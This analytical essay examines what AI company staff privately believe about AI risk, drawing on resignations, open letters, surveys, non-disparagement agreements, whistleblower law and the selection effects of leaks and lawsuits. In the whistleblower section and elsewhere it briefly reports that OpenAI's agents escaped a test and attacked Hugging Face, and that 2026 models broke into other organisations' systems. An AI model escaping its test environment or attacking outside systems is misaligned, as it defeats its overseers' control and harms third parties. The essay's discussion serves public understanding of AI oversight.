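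A huge audience does not make a warning more credible. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. Coxon's warning reached far more people than Sharma's, but that is not evidence that either warning was more accurate or sincere than the other.

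The people who stay are the hardest to interpret. In a post on Coxon, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether it would have been better for everyone if he had worked on the problem from within, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. An employee who thinks this way might be as frightened as Coxon, but their v is negative because leaving would mean giving up whatever influence they have. Even removing the cost of leaving would not persuade them to go unless the personal gain was large.

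Suppose that in some period 2% of worried employees resign with a public warning, and 0.2% of unworried ones do the same for other reasons. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of worry. Staying has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.98, which is almost no evidence. These figures are invented, but the same imbalance will appear whenever public resignations are rare. It is therefore a mistake to argue that AI staff can't be very afraid because nearly all of them still turn up for work, as Coxon did until 7 September 2026.

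Still, an employee with valuable shares who wasn't worried about the risk would also say they were working from within. Turner tried it, and his 25 pages seem to have achieved nothing, though that is one contract at one company. An employee who wants to stay and be believed could give up some of what makes staying attractive. At least one Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. That weakens the suspicion that they stay for the money, although it is better evidence of generosity than of worry about the risk.

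## Open letters and surveys of AI company staff

Most people at AI companies never resign, and the easiest way for them to speak publicly about risk is to sign an open letter. Thirteen current and former employees signed one in June 2024, asking for the freedom to warn people. In July 2026 more than a thousand signed another, alongside several of their bosses, asking the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. The second letter drew far more signatures, but it was also much safer to sign.

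### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The other named signatories, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left their companies.

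They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with shares that someone has already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff criticise it openly about risk, as long as they protect trade secrets.
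- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

The fourth goes furthest, though the signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal.

The signatories also wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They disclosed none of this information, though the claim reads like an accusation that the companies are hiding known hazards. Any company that tests its products has unpublished results, so the claim would be true whether those results were alarming or dull. But the signatories could hardly have revealed much without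 breaking the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about, so their silence doesn't show that they had nothing to reveal. Three months later, Saunders (2024) attached the letter to his Senate testimony, in which he did disclose how easily engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models.

The letter is better evidence that the signatories distrusted AI companies than that they feared AI. They mentioned extinction once, at the end of a list that began with inequality and misinformation, and said they were hopeful that the risks could be managed. They were blunter about the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Someone could have signed whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

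The four anonymous OpenAI employees presumably thought that giving their names would harm them in some way. They also gained no fame by signing, so they probably meant what they signed. But they were four of more than a thousand employees at the company at the time.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

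The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The website listed 1,171 the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 1,324 on 2 August.

Dario Amodei and at least four other co-founders of Anthropic signed: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. So did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by August. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, both named signatories in 2024, signed again. Ziegler had since moved to Anthropic.

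Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter were agreeing with their employers, since Stan reports that both companies officially endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the letter, according to the radio station WDEZ.

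Signing also did not commit anyone to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause. In the same article, Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, called it striking that such bitter rivals agreed. Their agreement is somewhat less striking because, under its terms, each company would slow down only if the others did.

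Anthropic's later prospectus fits this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises it as saying that the company will not pace the frontier on its own. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. So Anthropic told investors that it depends on the process that its chief executive and hundreds of its staff had asked Washington to help control. The company could sincerely hold both positions, as with Amodei's September essay, but this does mean that the signatures did not require Anthropic to give anything up.

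Another reason to doubt OpenAI's endorsement is that, as Willison points out, it also signed an industry letter dated 24 July defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so AI development would be harder to pace if powerful ones were widespread. OpenAI may expect open models to stay well behind the frontier, in which case it could sincerely support both letters. Still, the letters are in tension, and OpenAI signed them within about ten days of each other.

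### What share of staff signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of names on 28 July, under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. At that point, 533 of the signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The 533 signatories would be 10% of that headcount, but the company was probably smaller in July, so the real share was probably higher. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in mid-July, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), which makes its share about 7%. That headcount may be out of date, because Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* describes a plan to grow from the same 4,500 to about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI had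 reached 6,000 employees by July, 5.5% of its staff signed on the first day.

If the people who signed over the next few days were spread across the companies in the same way, the shares by 2 August were nearer 12% at Anthropic and 9% at OpenAI, using the smaller headcount. A share for Google or Meta would mean little, because most of their employees don't work on frontier models. Some of the signatories don't work on these models either. They include a Meta engineer from the division that makes virtual-reality headsets, and a recruiter and salespeople at Anthropic.

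These percentages are evidence against the idea that staff had to sign. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter within days threatening to leave unless he came back. They had money at stake, and their colleagues were watching. If OpenAI's staff had felt anything like that pressure in July 2026, far more than 7% would have signed.

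It is tempting to conclude that the other 90% or so were not worried, but that doesn't follow. Let w be the share of staff who are worried, p the chance that a worried person signs and q the chance that an unworried one does. Then

share who sign = w × p + (1 − w) × q

Anthropic's 10% signing rate could mean that 20% of the staff were worried, half of them signed and nobody else did. It could also mean that 90% were worried and only 11% of them signed. Or half the staff might have been worried, with 15% of those signing and 5% of the rest going along with their colleagues. Since nobody knows what share of the worried or unworried staff signed, the number of signatures is very weak evidence of how common the worry is.

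Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 of the 1,134, were anonymous, which is surprising for a letter that their employers supported. Some may have feared online abuse or a future employer's reaction, or may not have wanted to be publicly associated with politics. An anonymous signature can't impress a manager, so these 267 are slightly better evidence of sincere agreement than the same number of named ones.

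### What the signatories had in common

People signed *Pacing the Frontier* for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted it introduced with more care. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, which is a good reason to sign even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and those with strong feelings were presumably more likely to do so.

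The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also observes that the signatories disagree with each other. Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed, and six weeks later they were publicly disagreeing about whether to halt training.

A more demanding statement from October 2025 got a very different response. Its supporters called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signatures from current employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta or xAI. It lists nobody from the leadership of these companies. The only chief executive who signed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese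 company Z.ai.

The number of staff signing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 15 to 1,054 in nine months. Private worry can't have grown seventyfold, even though staff had new reasons for it, above all the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed a week before the July letter. Most of the difference must come from what the two statements asked for and whether the companies approved. This is the best reason not to treat the 1,054 signatures as separate warnings. It is also a reason not to read much into the earlier 15, because some people who privately favoured a ban would have kept quiet when their leaders did.

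### Hubinger and Marks

An employee reveals more by going beyond the approved wording than by signing it. Evan Hubinger did so in September 2026, when he backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to The Next Web, he also wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Both parts were more specific than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*, which Hubinger had also signed. He named a figure and a date, and criticised his employer's progress a few weeks before it filed to sell shares. He was probably not risking his job, though, because Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% was about as high.

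He is also an unusual employee. The Next Web calls him a serving executive, but the July list gives his title as "Alignment Stress-Testing Lead", a research job that would attract someone already afraid of AI. Although his number is good evidence of his own beliefs, it is poor evidence of what a typical Anthropic engineer believes. He also claimed to speak for his colleagues, and he knows them better than outsiders do. The Next Web concludes that "everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real", which is a lot to infer from two people's posts.

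The list of signatories gives some support to the impression of Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. At least five of the company's co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with about a tenth of the staff as a whole. This support is weak because the founders also had the strongest reasons to be seen supporting a letter that the company had endorsed.

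If he is right, senior people may be more worried because they see test results and forecasts that junior staff don't, in which case their worry is a clue to something outsiders can't see. Or they may be more worried because of when they joined. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safety, and the first people they hired probably shared their fears. Many of the thousands who arrived later may have come for an interesting, well-paid job at a famous company. This could explain the pattern even if senior staff knew nothing special. Comparing people of the same rank who joined in different years would help to separate the two explanations, as would asking the same people before and after a promotion.

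### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can put the same question to everybody, including people who would never sign a letter. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one in this field, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded.

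Respondents were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

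The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on how the researchers asked, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. Hubinger is a good deal more worried than the typical respondent was, even though his "more than 10%" is similar to many of their answers. He was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while they could also count disempowerment and allow at least a century for the outcome.

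The third row should not be possible if everyone answered consistently. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first, yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Since a change of wording can double the typical answer, anyone comparing what people say in private with what they say in public has to ask the identical question both times.

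The bigger problem with using the survey to judge AI companies is that it polled people who publish conference papers, most of whom don't work at frontier AI companies. Their answers also predate the models that alarmed company staff in 2026. The survey supports Alexander's point that experts with no tie to the big companies worry too, but it doesn't measure what people inside those companies think.

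In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied. The first question asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. High numbers were to be expected from people who had chosen to work on the risk, and the questions covered outcomes other than extinction.

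In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Nearly all agreed, for example, that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it. Their answers show what they wanted companies to do, but people can want careful testing without expecting a disaster.

None of these surveys questioned a random sample of staff at the companies that train the most capable models, and none compared anonymous answers with named ones. Coxon claimed that executives are more frightened than they sound, and critics claimed that they are less so, but neither side had such data.

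### A survey that would answer the question

An outside organisation could survey a company's staff if the company gave it the staff list. It would draw names at random and keep contacting those who didn't reply, because an open invitation would mostly attract people with strong opinions. The survey would ask a precise question, such as whether the person thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2040. It would also record rank, team and year of joining, to test Marks's claim. The safety evaluators who now have access to Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to run it.

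The organisers would then split the sample at random, telling one half that their answers would appear under their names and the other half that nobody would learn who said what. More of the anonymous half should say yes if Coxon is right that people tone down their fears for the press, and fewer should if the warnings are a sales pitch that staff feel obliged to repeat. If the true figures were 50% and 40%, the survey would need about 390 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is about 15% of Anthropic's staff.

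Some people in the named half would refuse to answer, and they might well be the most worried or the least worried. The organisers could reduce this problem by also asking everyone the question anonymously, some weeks apart, so that they at least knew what the refusers thought.

Staff might not trust a promise of anonymity, especially at a company that expects lawsuits. Stanley Warner, a statistician, proposed a way round this in 1965, called randomised response. In a later version of his method, each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one answers yes, whatever they think, and anyone who rolls a six answers no. Everyone else tells the truth. Then

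share answering yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 40% answer yes, the true share is 35%. Even if a court orders the organisers to hand over their files, a "yes" proves little about the person who gave it. The method also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points either way to about 4.6, so the anonymous half would have to be larger.

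The method works much less well for executives, and most of the argument is about whether they are sincere. A company might have only a dozen people senior enough for their beliefs to count as the company's, and with twelve dice rolls the margin of error would be more than 40 percentage points either way.

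## Confidentiality agreements and what silence shows

Many people who left AI companies had signed agreements limiting what they could say, so outsiders could not count on them to speak more freely than current staff, even though they no longer had to please a manager there. Some had also promised not to mention that they had signed, so outsiders could not distinguish them from people who had no complaints.

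### Three promises that keep people quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to disclose what they learned at work, such as test results or security flaws, but they can still call the company reckless if they rely on public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and uses nothing confidential. Some agreements also ban any mention of the agreement, so the person can't explain their silence.

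People bound by a confidentiality agreement tend to offer the public opinions with little evidence, roughly as the Right to Warn signatories did. If they are bound by a non-disparagement agreement, the public hears only praise from them or nothing at all. When that agreement is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or isn't allowed to voice them.

Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, had signed an agreement that barred him and the company from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about each other and kept its own "terms and existence" confidential. It made exceptions for reporting crimes and for whistleblowing that British employment law protects. But he could not have told a journalist that he disliked the company's strategy, or that a contract stopped him from saying so.

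OpenAI's agreement made anyone who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which collected the wording, interpreted it as forbidding any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed such an agreement, thought this reading was far too broad. But someone deciding whether to publish a criticism would have had to worry that a court might accept it.

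### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign confidentiality agreements since at least 2017, and from 2019 it put their vested shares at risk if they refused. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign, but in two cases Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that refusing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

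Another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he would be excluded from future share sales. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so this could have made his shares almost worthless to him.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's confidentiality agreements in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. A spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

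Sam Altman apologised the next day for the threat to people's shares and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Within days Vox published documents that made his denial harder to believe. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds the staff's shares, which contained several clauses allowing OpenAI to take shares back. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. In a leaked message, Kwon said the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier.

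The signature shows Altman had the chance to know, but executives do sign long legal documents without reading them. The evidence is weaker than in the tobacco case, where a scientist gave Philip Morris's president information that the president later contradicted on television. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares, may well be true, because most people signed and the company had no need to carry out the threat.

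On 22 May OpenAI said it would drop the clauses and release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (also quoted by Quartz). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered most of them. Piper wrote in a comment on the forum post that the mutual agreements included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders. If she was right, some of the people at Anthropic who knew OpenAI best could not freely criticise it.

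When OpenAI released people from non-disparagement clauses, it did not always lift the ban on mentioning the agreement. One person who had worked there in 2017 got an email lifting the clause, then realised that announcing this would reveal that the clause had existed. They asked OpenAI for permission to talk about it, and OpenAI agreed.

In July the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements, and a letter of 1 July asked the agency to act on it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Discouraging reports to regulators was a more serious charge than stopping people from criticising the company in public. A month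 later, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed to them. The answer would be direct evidence of how often staff thought they had information the government should have.

### Anthropic's agreements

After OpenAI's reversal, one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged that his company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had never tied these terms to vested shares, and it had begun removing them in June 2024. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had and to raise safety concerns. He also said that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them, but Nanda's had clearly barred him from doing so.

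Anthropic put less pressure on Nanda than OpenAI put on its departing employees. He had no shares to lose, received a cash payment for signing, and could consult an independent lawyer at the company's expense. His agreement kept him from sharing a mostly favourable opinion of Anthropic for two years. After the company released him, he wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to push AI capabilities forward and make the race worse without clearly explaining its reasons.

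### How much silence is worth

Suppose a calm former employee never criticises the company, and a worried one who has signed an agreement stays silent 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of calm is then

1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05

An outsider who started out 50% confident that the person was calm should end up at about 51%. If the company lifts the agreement and worried people now stay silent only 60% of the time, the ratio becomes

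1 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.67

Silence would then raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to about 63%, which makes it modest evidence of calm.

If the agreement is secret, outsiders use the wrong ratio. They assume that the person is free to talk and move to 63% when they should have stopped at 51%. The mistake grows with the number of people. Suppose ten people have left, and either all ten are worried or all ten are calm. If each decides independently whether to speak, their silence has a combined ratio of about 165 without the agreement and about 1.67 with it, which is about the same as the ratio for one silent person who is free to talk.

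These figures are invented, and 60% is probably too low. A comment on the forum post, apparently by Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, says that as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI had never affected her decisions. She had also assumed that the agreement she signed did not cover reasonable criticism. If most people felt this way, lifting the agreement would change little. If a worried person stays silent 90% of the time even when free to speak, the ratio is only 1.11.

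A non-disparagement agreement allows praise, so calm people do not always stay silent. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Suppose that, under an agreement, 20% of calm people say publicly that all is well, while 5% of worried people say the same and another 5% criticise the company. Then 80% of calm people and 90% of worried people stay silent, so silence is slight evidence of worry. On these numbers, calm people are four times as likely as worried people to praise the company, but the true ratio is likely to be lower when the company can make the speaker's shares hard to sell.

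### Why good news does not always come out

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers on why we should expect a firm that is free to disclose its product's quality to do so, and why silence is therefore evidence of bad news. Suppose that products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that firms can prove their scores at no cost. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers assume an average score of 50, so firms that score above 50 publish. Buyers then assume that a silent firm scores about 25, so firms above 25 publish too. This continues until every firm except the worst has a reason to publish.

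The argument needs buyers to know that the silent firm could have disclosed its score. Suppose instead that half of all firms can't publish, perhaps because the details would help attackers, and that buyers can't tell which. Let t be the score that buyers assume for a silent firm. Firms that are free to publish do so if they score above t, so

t = (50 + t²/200) ÷ (1 + t/100)

The solution is about 41. A firm that scores 30 can now stay silent and be treated as if it scored 41. An AI company with worrying test results is in a similar position if its rivals withhold their own results for good security reasons.

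Grossman and Milgrom's argument also fails for former employees because they can't prove what they believe. A worried person can write that all is well as easily as a calm one can. In their argument, the firm decides whether to disclose and gains from good news, but at OpenAI the company wrote the rules and the employees held the information.

When OpenAI released former employees from the agreement in May 2024, it accidentally tested whether they would share good news. The forum post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, but by about the end of the month only five had publicly said they were free of it. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had left many people out without saying so. Piper was confident that it had not, because about half a dozen former employees she had already been talking to all told her they had been released, and she had heard from nobody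 who was still bound. If she was right, nearly everyone kept harmless good news about themselves private. The emails had gone out only about a week earlier, and the ban on mentioning the agreement may have held some people back, but this is still a reason not to infer much from former employees' silence.

### Other reasons to say nothing

Hilton thought most of his former colleagues either didn't want to join a public controversy or weren't inclined to criticise OpenAI. Some were taking their time deciding what to say, and others still feared retaliation. Barnes put more weight on confidentiality agreements and informal pressure. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. She also thought many researchers wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners.

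Current staff have unvested shares to think about, and both current and former staff may need a job at another AI company later. Some may fear that criticising the more careful company would help a less careful rival. Others think they can do more good by arguing from inside.

Someone worried about the risk could have any of these reasons for staying silent, and someone who isn't worried could have several of them. Unless outsiders know which reasons applied, silence is very weak evidence of whether a person was worried, even after the company has cancelled its confidentiality agreements.

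### What former OpenAI staff said once they were free

The Right to Warn letter appeared less than two weeks after the release, and five former OpenAI employees signed it by name. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, and Grassley's letter quotes staff who said the company had "squeezed" the process. In September William Saunders told the Senate that engineers could easily have stolen the company's models.

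In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of certain company practices and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had worked at OpenAI but was by then at Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness. Altman's signature on the share papers makes such a charge somewhat easier to believe.

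Saunders described a real danger that outsiders had not known about. The rushed tests were a failure of care, but nobody reported that the tests had missed a particular hazard in GPT-4o. Most of the other statements were about broken promises, weak oversight and Altman's honesty. So releasing former employees from their confidentiality agreements revealed more distrust of OpenAI's leaders than hidden knowledge of hazards.

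The lack of revelations is weak evidence that OpenAI had no dangerous secrets, because the company had lifted only the ban on criticism. Its former employees still had to keep what they had learned at work confidential, including test results. There may also have been little to reveal about the models of 2024, which were far less capable than those that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

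Later complaints reached the public through journalists. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that staff had told OpenAI's executives that model tests were poorly supervised, and that the executives dismissed the concern to avoid delaying releases. If the report is accurate, the executives heard about a hazard from staff before the public did.

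### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly don't cover dangers that break no law, as the Right to Warn signatories complained. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and then attacked Hugging Face. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the example of an employee who foresaw that the agents might escape and warned the government. It is unclear whether current US law would have protected that person.

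| Protection | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union's AI Act channel | Reports to the European Commission's AI Office of breaches of the Act | Open since November 2025; protection against retaliation was due from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Reports of security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | Introduced in May 2025; still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
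| Amendment to the annual US defence bill | Nearly the same, extended to contractors | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Company policies | Varies; Anthropic has an anonymous line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection. The final law protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified.

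The federal bill would cover many more situations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with senators from both parties, and 22 groups later wrote to the chairman of the committee that holds it, according to his office. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass that bill every year.

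Even if the federal bill passes, it may not change much of what the public hears, because it protects only people who go to the government or their own managers. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the whistleblower support group AIWI, proposes also protecting people who go public when other routes have failed or are futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Without that change, a regulator could learn about a hazard while the public heard nothing. A general fear of extinction also might not count as a "specific" danger.

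It can also be hard for an employee to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues point out that, whichever account is true, people still at the company will draw their own conclusions.

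The best-known disclosures of 2026 did not come through these official channels. Coxon posted on X, unnamed sources spoke to Reuters and Axios, and outside researchers found the German wiki. But official reports are normally confidential, so people may have made some the public has not heard about. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of SB 53 reports every year, which will at least show whether staff are using the law.

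Companies could also make silence more informative. Barnes describes a colleague's idea that a company mark some of its public claims as "underlined statements" and let employees anonymously post corrections beside them. A promise to pause training at a certain level of danger would be a good candidate. If employees trusted the anonymity and nobody corrected the promise, outsiders would have some reason to think that employees believed it.

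## How leaks, lawsuits and departures select the evidence

Almost everything outsiders know about what AI company staff privately believe came out because someone sued, leaked something or resigned. None of these gives a fair sample of what staff think. This selection effect can mislead even a reader who interprets every document correctly.

### What lawsuits leave out

Lawyers can demand documents about the matter in dispute. In the tobacco cases this was mostly the danger of smoking. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was about promises to a charity, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the lawyers to that subject. She told them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*), and also said, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case" (The A.V. Club, *OpenAI trial judge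 tells Elon Musk to knock it off*). An executive's private estimate of the chance of extinction would be the best test of sincerity, but it was nearly irrelevant to the case.

Safety researchers' documents can fall outside a case for the same reason. Musk's companies also sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's products, and xAI requested documents from Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. According to 9to5Mac, the request was weakened because Leike had worked on a separate project and had no part in the Apple deal.

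Lawyers then choose among the documents they have. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limited both sides in Musk's case to the exhibits on their lists, and they had to publish only those admitted in evidence. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case. OpenAI's lawyers showed a selfie of Greg Brockman with smiling employees, while Musk's lawyers chose to show Brockman's diary. Opposing lawyers fill in what the other side omits, but only on the questions in dispute. Neither side had much reason to show what anyone at OpenAI thinks of its current models.

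Companies can also withhold documents as privileged. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* lists drafts of presentations to a scientific committee among the documents that cigarette makers were still withholding. People tend to consult lawyers when they are worried, so privilege probably removes more documents that express worry than documents that don't.

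Most plaintiffs also look for evidence that a company worried in private about a danger while reassuring the public. In November 2026, for example, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over its chatbot Grok, alleging that the companies behind it told users its safeguards worked while it produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Hardly anyone sues a company for warning too much, so lawsuits are more likely to expose a company that understates a danger than one that overstates it. A company may still produce evidence of private calm in its own defence, but that evidence would probably concern the product in the lawsuit rather than the risk of a global catastrophe.

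### What leaks favour

A person who leaks a document usually risks being fired or sued. Few people would take that risk to release a document showing that their colleagues are untroubled, and a journalist who received one would struggle to make a story of it. Leaks therefore make the people inside a company look more alarmed, and the company more reckless, than a random selection of its papers would.

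But most newspapers would print a leaked message in which an executive called the talk of extinction nonsense meant for investors. The absence of such a leak is therefore better evidence than the absence of leaked memos in which nothing much is wrong. It is only slightly better, because an employee who shares the executive's opinion has little reason to expose him, and may own shares that would lose value if he did.

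The tobacco industry's documents offer a rare chance to check whether a leak misled its readers. The first Brown & Williamson papers, which Stanton Glantz and the university library put online in 1994, were about 10,000 pages chosen by whoever stole or leaked them. Lawsuits then produced millions more. Judge Kessler's findings from that much larger record agreed with the main conclusion that Glantz and his colleagues had drawn from the early papers, that the companies knew nicotine was addictive. But a full search rarely follows a leak, and nobody knows how many other leaks would prove as reliable.

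### Who leaves and who joins

A worried employee who resigns may publish a warning, but a calm one who leaves for better pay will probably just thank their colleagues. Reporters have no reason to call the second person. Publicized departures therefore make a company's former staff look more worried than they are as a group.

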